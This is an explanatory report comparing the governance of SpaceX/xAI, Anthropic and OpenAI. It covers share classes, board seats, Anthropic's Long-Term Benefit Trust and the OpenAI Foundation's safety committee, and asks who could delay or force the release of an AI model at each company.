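SpaceX's other shareholders can't outvote Musk, and it is harder for them to put a proposal on the ballot than it is for shareholders at most American companies. Federal rules usually let someone who has held $2,000 of stock for three years submit a proposal, such as a request for a report on how the company tests its models. SpaceX has adopted a stricter rule that Texas allows. A shareholder or group must hold either $1 million of stock or 3 per cent of the voting shares for at least six months, and must canvass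 holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk have only about 18 per cent of the votes in total, so anyone making a proposal would have to canvass him.

Suing the directors on the company's behalf is harder still, because it requires 3 per cent of all outstanding shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. At Anthropic, a $2 million shareholding is enough to sue over the balancing duty. Among the shareholders named in the filing, only Musk and the funds that Gracias runs held enough to sue alone. Big investment funds might reach 3 per cent together, but they rarely sue over how a company is run.

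Shareholders who get that far must normally go to the Texas Business Court, a specialised state court. If another court makes a final decision not to transfer a case there, the case goes to compulsory arbitration in Houston under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Either way, shareholders give up their right to a jury and can't bring a class action unless SpaceX agrees. SpaceX admits in the filing that a claim could cost more to bring than a shareholder could win, and that courts might reject some of these rules.

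Once a case begins, Texas law also presumes that the directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A shareholder has to disprove this and then show that a breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. After an AI accident, SpaceX's shareholders would find it harder to win a settlement like the one Boeing's directors agreed to in Delaware, unless they could show that SpaceX's directors had deliberately ignored the danger.

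None of this stops regulators or victims from suing xAI, but it leaves investors few ways to press SpaceX for either caution or speed.

### What Musk's pay rewards

Musk's salary is $54,080 a year. The rest of his pay consists of two awards of restricted Class B shares. He earns the larger award, of a billion shares, in 15 steps as SpaceX's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but only if SpaceX has also established a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The smaller award, of 302 million shares, has 12 steps between market values of $1.065 trillion and $6.565 trillion, and also requires data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

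The smaller award began at xAI in November 2025 and originally depended only on xAI's valuation. By the time of the merger, Musk had met the first target and received 25 million shares. In March, SpaceX cancelled the whole award, including these shares, and replaced it with the current one. The merger therefore removed a reward that Musk could have earned just by raising xAI's valuation, which a well-timed release might have done.

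Neither award has terms about the safety of AI models, and neither can pay out soon, so they should have little effect on whether Grok launches this month or next. Over several years, the data-centre condition rewards building AI capacity in space as fast as possible.

The shares Musk already owns outright probably matter more. In May he had about 4.8 billion, excluding unearned awards and unused options, worth some $640 billion at $135 each. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost him $64 billion, so few people have more to lose from a serious accident at xAI. But he would also gain more than anyone if a successful model raised the price, and he alone decides how to weigh that gain against the risk.

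### The argument over founder control

Big pension funds generally oppose arrangements like these. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association that includes many public pension funds, wants every share to carry one vote. If a newly listed company insists on unequal votes, the council asks for them to expire within seven years. It also objects to forcing shareholders into arbitration. The funds' main argument is that managers who can't be removed will eventually make mistakes that no one can correct. Because the funds own shares in nearly every large company, an AI disaster would also hurt them wherever it began.

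SpaceX defends its governance by pointing to its mission and its record. The company says that its plans could take longer than investors expect, and that some, such as energy production on Mars, belong to industries that don't exist yet. Shareholders who could replace the chief executive after two bad years might never have let it develop reusable rockets. SpaceX also argues in the filing that its takeover defences get better terms for everyone by making bidders negotiate first. The board says it considers the current leadership structure appropriate, but doesn't explain why one person should be chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer.

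Freedom from impatient shareholders could also protect a cautious founder who delayed a model, but it did not lead to caution at xAI. Musk has warned about AI for over a decade, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. According to the filing, he became chief executive of xAI that same month. He had full control of the company when it released Grok 4 without a safety report and when Grok generated images undressing people on request.

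Founder control could still turn out well if Musk changed his mind, because he could quickly impose stricter testing. But he could cancel it just as quickly, and the other shareholders would have no say in either decision.

### The talks with Tesla

A merger would extend this control to Tesla, where Musk doesn't yet have it. He owns about 20 per cent of the company and has long wanted more. In early 2024 he threatened to leave unless his control increased, according to The Irish Times' *Tesla board explores new pay deal for Elon Musk* (2025).

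On 20 October, Musk announced the two special committees of independent directors. Singh names their members in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, citing the Financial Times. Roelof Botha and Randy Glein negotiate for SpaceX, and Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs advise them. Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung negotiate for Tesla, and Evercore advises them. Ira Ehrenpreis, who sits on both boards, is on neither committee.

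Some of these directors have long-standing ties to Musk. Botha was finance chief at PayPal, which Musk co-founded. Denholm and Wilson-Thompson formed the committee that considered a new Tesla pay package for Musk in 2025. Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick had cancelled his 2018 package, writing in January 2024 that Tesla's directors behaved "like supine servants of an overweening master". Wilson-Thompson then reviewed that package alone and found it appropriate. Delaware's supreme court restored it in December 2025 because it considered cancellation too drastic a remedy.

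Musk is staying out of the committees' discussions but has publicly called the merger a good idea, so all five negotiators know what their chief executive wants. According to International Business Times, people involved in the talks told Reuters that his remarks might draw more shareholder scrutiny and delay the process by weeks.

The independent committees at Tesla and SpaceX must approve the merger, and then both boards must, according to International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026). At SpaceX, Musk's votes would decide the outcome. At Tesla, holders of more than half of all outstanding shares must agree, so a shareholder who doesn't vote in effect votes no.

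This is a high bar, but lower than requiring approval from Tesla's other shareholders alone. International Business Times' *Musk Says Tesla and SpaceX Have Merger Committees* warns against confusing it with a "majority of the minority" vote, in which the controlling or conflicted shareholder's votes don't count. If Musk votes his 20 per cent in favour, the deal needs another 30 per cent of the shares, which is less than two-fifths of the 80 per cent held by other shareholders.

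The effect on votes depends on the terms, which the committees haven't agreed. As an illustration, suppose that SpaceX buys Tesla with new Class A shares at the companies' rough values in October, $2 trillion for SpaceX and $1.5 trillion for Tesla. The May shareholdings, adjusted for the June listing, then give these results:

| | Votes at Tesla now | Shares in the combined company | Votes in the combined company |
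|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 20% | 35% | 75% |
| Tesla's other shareholders | 80% | 34% | 11% |
| SpaceX's other shareholders | None, unless they also own Tesla shares | 31% | 14% |

Tesla's other shareholders would own about a third of the combined company but have only a ninth of the votes. Today they could, at least in theory, elect a board that refused to put Grok in Tesla's cars or replaced Musk as chief executive, but they could no longer do so after such a merger. They would also find it hard to challenge the merger's terms in court, because Tesla, too, is now a Texas corporation and requires shareholders to hold 3 per cent of its shares to sue on its behalf.

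The merger would change less for xAI itself. Musk would still make the final decision on each release, and he could draw on the income from another large business. But the combined company would also control the cars and humanoid robots in which xAI's models could run, so a faulty release could cause physical harm as well as harm online.

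## Who can stop a release at Anthropic now that it is listed?

Anthropic's managers can hold back a model at any time. If they want to release one, only the board can overrule them from inside the company, and that takes four of its seven directors. Musk's votes decide who sits on SpaceX's board, whereas Anthropic's seven founders share that power with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can freely choose only three directors, and to fill a fourth seat it needs the agreement of a committee that the founders will probably control. Investors who bought shares in November cannot stop or force a release.

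### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five share classes. Three of them carry no financial rights, and two of those three have only one share each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic describes their voting rights in its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share on general matters, 49.9 per cent in total |
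| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own | None | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including elections for the directors that the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes the directors who make up most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |

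Class F's voting weight adjusts to the number of other shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, each would carry half as much of the vote and Class F would still carry 50.1 per cent. Outside investors therefore lose any general vote in which the founders oppose them.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders in Founder LLC, including chief executive Dario Amodei, has one vote, so any four can usually decide how to use Class F. Some decisions need more than a simple majority. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member of the LLC.

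If the founders can't reach a majority, Class F's votes generally split in the same proportions as Class A holders' votes. The seven founders will always reach a majority on a yes-or-no question if none of them abstains. But if one left, the other six could tie three to three, and the Class A vote would decide the outcome.

The founders also own Class A shares, which they may vote as they like. At the end of September, their holdings ranged from 241.4 million shares for Daniela Amodei, the company's president, to 245.3 million for her brother Dario, according to Financial Express. Together they held 1.70 billion, including some options, out of roughly 13.2 billion shares outstanding. If the founders all voted the same way, they would have roughly 56 per cent of the general vote.

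Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, about 5 per cent of the company counting shares that employees and others may receive later. The fund will give money to charitable organisations and may support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but they give whoever runs it no votes.

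### The seven seats on the board

In early October, Anthropic's board had six directors and one empty seat. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) used the charter then in force to work out who had chosen each director. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes who chooses directors under the arrangements for the listing.

| Seat | Director in early October | Who chooses the director after the listing |
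|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Voting shareholders, so in practice the founders |
| 2 | Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Voting shareholders, so in practice the founders |
| 3 | Yasmin Razavi | Voting shareholders, so in practice the founders |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| 5 | Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House | The trust |
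| 6 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| 7 | Empty | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |

The founders can keep the Amodeis in the first two board seats for as long as Class F lasts. Investors from the private funding rounds used to fill the third seat, because their preferred shares let them elect Razavi without the founders. When Anthropic listed, these investors lost their only guaranteed seat, and the founders' majority now decides who fills it.

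The trust can elect and remove the directors in the next three seats by itself. Hastings is the lead independent director, while Liddell and Narasimhan form the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan has no background in AI research, but as a drug company's chief executive he has to judge whether test results are good enough to start selling a product.

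The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the nominating committee's consent to appoint or remove this person. The empty seat is probably this one, since the trust had already chosen three other directors. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic is a controlled company, and Nasdaq therefore allows Daniela Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee that can reject the trust's candidate.

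The trust's majority has also been fragile in practice. In April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust made up most of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month, leaving the trust with three of the six remaining directors. The trust still had not replaced him in early October. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the trust "kinda" elects a majority.

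### The people on the trust

The trust has five places and four members:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a research institute on national security.
- Ben Bernanke was chairman of the US Federal Reserve and joined the trust this summer.
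- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the last three well. None has made a career in AI safety, although Stubbs has written about whether other scientists can reproduce research done with AI. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024.

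Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This should keep the founders and investors from filling the trust with friends, unless private agreements allow it. In October, loops complained that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might restrict the trust's choice of directors.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can't sell the Class T share, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to avoid a fight with its managers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, though there is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. Barring trustees from joining Anthropic for a few years after they leave the trust would remove this incentive.

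### How the founders can overrule the trust

The founders can't abolish the trust with Class F alone. According to NPR, they also need a majority of the voting shareholders. Employees could help them with their ordinary shares and with Class E, whose votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. The founders and employees can overrule the trust together, but it is less clear whether they could do so without any outside investors.

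If only Class A shares count towards the second majority, the founders and employees would probably need votes from other shareholders. NPR estimates that employees' holdings are worth $232 billion, which is between 2.4 and 2.8 billion shares, depending on the share price used. Adding the founders' 1.7 billion gives between 4.1 and 4.5 billion, or less if NPR's estimate already includes the founders' shares. That is well short of half of the roughly 13.2 billion shares outstanding, though the founders and employees would have a larger share of the vote than of the company because Class N shares don't vote. If Class E shares count as well, employees could supply the missing votes themselves.

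Outside investors would probably help the founders remove the trust in the most important kind of dispute, where the trust is holding up a profitable model that the founders want to sell, because many investors would want to sell it too. The founders would therefore find it easiest to remove the trust when it was blocking a popular but dangerous release. If the founders were cautious and the investors impatient, the trust would be safe from removal but would have little need to intervene.

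The Class T share has no expiry date. According to The Standard, if it ever passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But as at any public benefit corporation, those provisions leave directors free to approve or reject a release.

### If management wants to release a model that the trust thinks unsafe

Suppose the trustees hear on Monday that management will release a model on Thursday, but they think it needs another month of tests.

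The trust might not learn of a release in time to stop it. Under the October charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary release probably doesn't count as a transfer, because customers use Claude over the internet and never receive a copy of the model.

If the trustees do hear in time, they can object the same day, but management can ignore them. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and have to act through the board.

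The three directors the trust chose could ask for an urgent board meeting, which might take place within a day or two. Before the meeting, the safety and risk committee could question the staff who tested the model. But the three directors need a fourth vote to delay the release. If the seventh seat is empty and the board splits three to three, the motion fails and the release goes ahead. The October charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

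The trust could replace any of its three directors who refused to support the delay. As the only Class T shareholder, it might do this in writing within days, because Delaware law allows shareholders to act in writing unless the charter forbids it. But replacing directors wouldn't add a fourth vote for the delay. The new directors would also have to use their own judgement rather than take orders from the trust, because they would owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

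When all seven seats are full, the seventh director will often have the deciding vote. If this person sided with the trust's three, the board could order the delay and dismiss a chief executive who disobeyed. The founders couldn't quickly reverse this. Their general votes don't let them remove the three directors in the trust's ordinary seats, and removing the seventh takes more than the nominating committee's consent. They could try to change the trust, but a listed company usually needs several weeks to organise a shareholder vote, and by then the testers would have had most of their month.

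Without any votes on the board, the trustees could also resign in protest or, if their agreement with the company allows it, criticise the release in public. Investors would probably take the resignation of Bernanke or Stubbs over an unsafe model as bad news, so the threat is stronger now that Anthropic has a public share price. It would work best before the launch, because Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on its own or its partners' servers but can't undo a cyberattack that someone has already carried out with it.

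It would be even harder for the trust to stop Anthropic from training a model. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from July 2026, considers five things that might lead Anthropic to delay its next training run: the company's own safety framework, its customers, the partners who finance its computing, public shareholders and the trust. The essay dismisses all but the trust. But a training run has no launch date for outsiders to notice, so the trustees would depend even more on managers to tell them about it.

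### If investors want a delayed model released

Suppose that management has held a model back for three months, the share price has fallen by 15 per cent, and investors want the model released. They can sell their shares within seconds, which hurts the staff and founders but doesn't oblige anyone to release the model. They can also write to the board or campaign publicly. A shareholder resolution calling for the release would only be a request, because the directors of a Delaware company are in charge of such decisions.

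Replacing the directors wouldn't work either, because Class F holders can outvote all outside investors combined. Even if the founders were deadlocked and the investors won the election, the investors would fill only three of the seven seats. Suing the board over the delay would probably fail, since directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit.

The remaining option is a takeover, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could make an unwanted merger or offer for its shares more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Buying every Class A share would cost more than $1 trillion and give the buyer only 49.9 per cent of the general vote, and the trust would still choose its directors.

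Investors would do better to persuade the founders, two of whom run the company. If those two changed their minds, they could release the model within days unless four directors objected. Anthropic's structure therefore protects cautious managers from investors much better than it protects the public from managers in a hurry.

### How much the founders and staff have at stake

The founders have the final say in most of these disputes, so their finances matter. Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. According to Lichtenberg, the seven have promised to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, although HeadTopics describes the pledge as 80 per cent of their personal wealth. A founder who gave away 80 per cent of the stake would keep around $4 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 10 per cent, that founder would lose $400 million and the charities $1.6 billion.

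The founders can give away most of their shares and keep control. Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give up 98 per cent of their shares and still help decide how to use Class F. After the pledged gifts, the founders would own less than 3 per cent of the company but hold at least 50.1 per cent of the general vote. With so small a stake, they would lose less themselves if a careless release caused an accident. A study by Masulis and colleagues found that a wider gap between voting power and ownership was associated with worse decisions for shareholders. But the executives in that study hadn't promised most of their fortunes to charity, so the comparison is loose.

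In 2025, long before the listing, Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares of staff who had been there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion then, and the listing's offer price valued it at more than 17 times that. Employees who sold the maximum kept at least four-fifths of their shares, and most of their wealth is probably still in the company.

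The lock-up ends by mid-May 2027 for most employees and by November for the founders, so staff who plan to sell have more reason to push for a quick release next summer than this winter. The employees with the most Class E votes have pledged the most shares to charity, which may make them less eager to profit from a quick release.

### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' majority can last for decades, but it is not permanent. If fewer than three of the seven founders remain eligible for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the Class F share after another 450 days, without paying for it. Closing Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. SpaceX has set no such limit on Musk's extra votes.

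As founders leave, control of the vote passes to fewer people. Once only three are left, any two of them can direct 50.1 per cent of the vote. If those two had each kept only 2 per cent of their present shares, they would together own less than 0.1 per cent of the company.

When Class F ends, so does Class E. Class A holders then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, while the trust keeps its seats. The board also splits into three groups with three-year terms, so investors can replace only some of its members each year. The trust would then become the most powerful body in Anthropic's governance. If it still had no member who understood AI safety research well, this would be a more serious weakness than it is now.

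### Does the structure protect safety or the founders?

Anthropic presents its structure as a way to protect its mission from market forces. In the prospectus it calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns that some decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long run.

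There is a reasonable case for trusting the founders. They have stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020, and they have sometimes differed from other companies on safety. Dario Amodei would need three others to win a Founder LLC vote, whereas Musk can decide alone at SpaceX. But seven friends and relatives who have worked together for years may all make the same mistake, especially since each has about $20 billion in one company.

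Founder control is also common among companies that list. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This might be because investors are most willing to accept fewer votes in the most promising companies. The figures measure only investors' returns, so they don't show whether such founders were more careful about harm to other people.

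Kahn reports that critics object to how little say the founders and the trust leave public shareholders over the company's direction. This is true, and Anthropic tells investors so. Whether it is bad for safety depends on how those shareholders would have used more votes. Most would probably have pressed for earlier releases, though large funds that own shares in every AI company might have asked for more caution.

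The criticism of the trust is more serious. The founders could keep investors out of release decisions with Class F alone. The trust adds a check on the founders, but they can refuse its choice for the deciding seat and, with enough help from employees or investors, remove the trust altogether. According to HeadTopics, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

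The trustees would also struggle to judge whether a model is safe. At least three of the four have demanding jobs elsewhere, and the evidence they would need comes mostly from Anthropic's own staff. *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, claims that the trust can ask outside experts to review the company's risk reports. This would help a good deal if true, but the blog is a weak source and the post appeared before Anthropic published its prospectus.

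The trust isn't publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model. It may never have needed to, or it may have persuaded managers in private, so we can infer little from this about how a real dispute would end. Anthropic could make the trust a stronger check by changing its rules so that the trust can fill the seventh seat without the founders' consent and the trustees see the safety results some weeks before each major release. Neither change would give investors more power to speed up a release.

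## Who can stop a release at OpenAI, before and after a listing?

A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company, can halt the release of a model without a vote of the company's board. Anthropic's trust has no such power. A listing would not by itself remove the committee's power, because that power doesn't depend on who owns the company's shares. It is less certain that the committee would use its power against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or would win if it did. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days.

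### From capped profits to ordinary shares

Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Donations could not pay for the computing it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole organisation, and investors had no vote on who they were. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

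By 2024 OpenAI wanted more money than it expected to raise on those terms. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, both supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. They pressed OpenAI to change it, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman argued in a letter to staff that the structure still had to change, because offering OpenAI's services to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. Živě.cz published the letter in Czech in *Elon Musk se může radovat. OpenAI zůstane neziskovou organizací*.

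On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, in which investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares. The Foundation received 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft about 27 per cent, according to Jacobs, in *OpenAI's next big project might be Wall Street*. Employees and other investors, such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital, held the remaining 47 per cent or so. The Foundation also has a warrant entitling it to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold over 15 years.

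Under the cap, all profits above the limit would have gone to the nonprofit. Investors now share in those profits too, so they have more to gain from a very powerful model.

The percentages fall whenever OpenAI issues new shares. If the new shares in a listing made up a tenth of the enlarged company, a 26 per cent stake would shrink to 23.4 per cent. The Foundation would still keep control, because its control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, and does not depend on the size of its financial stake.

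### The Foundation's powers

OpenAI agreed to the details in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in return for the state not opposing the deal. While the Foundation holds the Class N shares, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The board can also remove them, but both states' documents use the word "sole" only for the power to appoint.

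Under another clause, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to create shares that can vote in elections for directors, except for Class B shares that it issues in an acquisition. This exception would seem unnecessary if only the Foundation appoints directors, so Class B holders may have some vote on removing them. In that case, investors could dismiss a cautious board, though the Foundation would choose the replacements.

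A takeover bidder would also need the Foundation's approval, because OpenAI Group cannot sell itself or its important assets without it.

The two boards have mostly the same members, including Altman. When the new structure began, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board. OpenAI promised to have at least one more such director by 28 October 2026. Even then, if the company's board approved a risky release, most of the Foundation's directors would have to overrule a decision they had just taken part in. One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors learn what the company is planning, whereas Anthropic's trustees depend on managers to tell them.

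Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI tests and protects its models. At the time of the restructuring, the committee had four members, and all but Kolter sat on both boards. It can demand further safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the risk limits of OpenAI's safety framework, so managers can't avoid its control by writing a lenient framework. The Foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same safety information as its directors, but he could still miss a danger that managers don't report to the board.

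The committee is well protected from OpenAI's managers but poorly protected from the Foundation's other directors. If it ordered four more weeks of tests, managers who disagreed could turn to the Foundation's board. That board could reduce the committee's authority after giving California's attorney general advance notice. It could also appoint different members, which the memorandum lets it do without notice. The chair must stay off the company's board, but the agreed terms don't guarantee Kolter the post.

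### What the directors may weigh

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against the public's interests. On safety and security, though, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In the earlier invented example, they could not count the $2 billion of lost profit as a reason to release the model.

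A director could still bring money into the decision by arguing that OpenAI's mission requires it to earn enough to stay ahead of less careful companies. Directors could also treat the launch date as a commercial matter if the tests had found nothing alarming, and the memorandum doesn't define the line between safety and commercial matters.

The Foundation also has its own financial interest. If it still held 26 per cent of OpenAI at the latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, its shares would be worth $325 billion, and a 10 per cent fall would cost it $32.5 billion. The directors aren't allowed to protect this wealth as a shareholder's interest, but some may think of it as money for medical research and other charitable work. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict.

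The attorneys general are the main outsiders who can enforce these terms. Delaware's represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to its mission
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares
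- a move of either headquarters out of California.

California's officials can also meet senior managers every quarter and some of the Foundation's directors twice a year. But 21 days' advance notice gives them no veto and little time to prepare a case against a company this large. A later attorney general could also agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nothing showed the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Experts and campaigners also saw many ways the company could end up in charge, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. OpenAI (2025) had answered an earlier petition against its plans in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, saying that it complied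 with the law and that many of the critics' legal arguments failed once the facts were stated fairly. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had won concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritize safety.

OpenAI has paused training and shelved a model since Weissman made his remark, but this would count against his remark only if the Foundation had forced managers to act. The stronger evidence for his view is what happened when the nonprofit's board did try to impose its will.

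### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples in public. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his post as chair and resigned from the company the same day.

The dismissal was within the board's powers, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor could vote to reverse it. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back, but the directors hired a new interim chief executive instead. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal.

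Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many also stood to lose money. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to happen if the company collapsed. Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

This shows that control over appointments gives a board little power if the staff can move to a richer company that will hire them. The directors could have refused to give in, but they might then have controlled a nonprofit with few researchers and had no influence over how Microsoft used those who had left.

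Altman's dismissal is a less direct test of whether the committee could delay a model. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that it was caused by a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or the speed of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the cause, the staff were defending a popular leader against directors who would not explain their decision. Far fewer would probably resign because of a one-month delay for extra tests, especially if the committee published its reasons.

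A listing could make such a revolt either more or less likely. Employees could sell shares on an exchange without waiting for the company to arrange a sale, so they would have less reason to fear that a dispute would stop them from selling. But they would also see the share price fall within minutes if a release were halted. Those who had already sold enough to be rich could leave more easily, whichever side they took.

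### Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked a court to reverse OpenAI's restructuring, remove Altman and order $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports, and he accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning the charity into a business. In March 2025, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion before a trial but offered to hold the trial sooner (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

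On 18 May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two years for his claim that its leaders had enriched themselves unjustly. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called Musk's lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk does own a competitor, but that doesn't affect whether his accusation was true, and the jury didn't decide whether it was. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form told jurors to skip the remaining questions if they found that he had sued too late. So no court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose.

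Musk said he would appeal. Other claims in the case are still open, so he first asked the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, to enter a separate final judgment on the ones he had lost. By mid-August she had not done so, and he had not appealed. The remaining claims mostly concern competition, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft unlawfully shut out rivals such as xAI. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. On 1 July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate (MLex (2026)).

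Musk's companies have a separate competition case against OpenAI in Texas over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the trial will start on 15 March 2027 and last three or four days. OpenAI has asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. These cases could cost OpenAI money or restrict its contracts, but they threaten the Foundation's control much less than the claims that failed in May did.

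### How long OpenAI can stay private

In October 2025, Altman called a listing "the most likely path for us" because OpenAI would need so much capital. By March 2026 the company was preparing to list as early as the fourth quarter, according to *‘ChatGPT must be a productivity tool,’ OpenAI CEO tells staff* in Financial Express. In June it said some plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, and it has since put the listing off until at least 2027.

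OpenAI can wait mainly because of the money it has already raised. It says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. If it can spend all of that, the money would last about three years at the $40 billion it is expected to use up in 2027. But OpenAI has cut both the size and the target valuation of its new private funding round.

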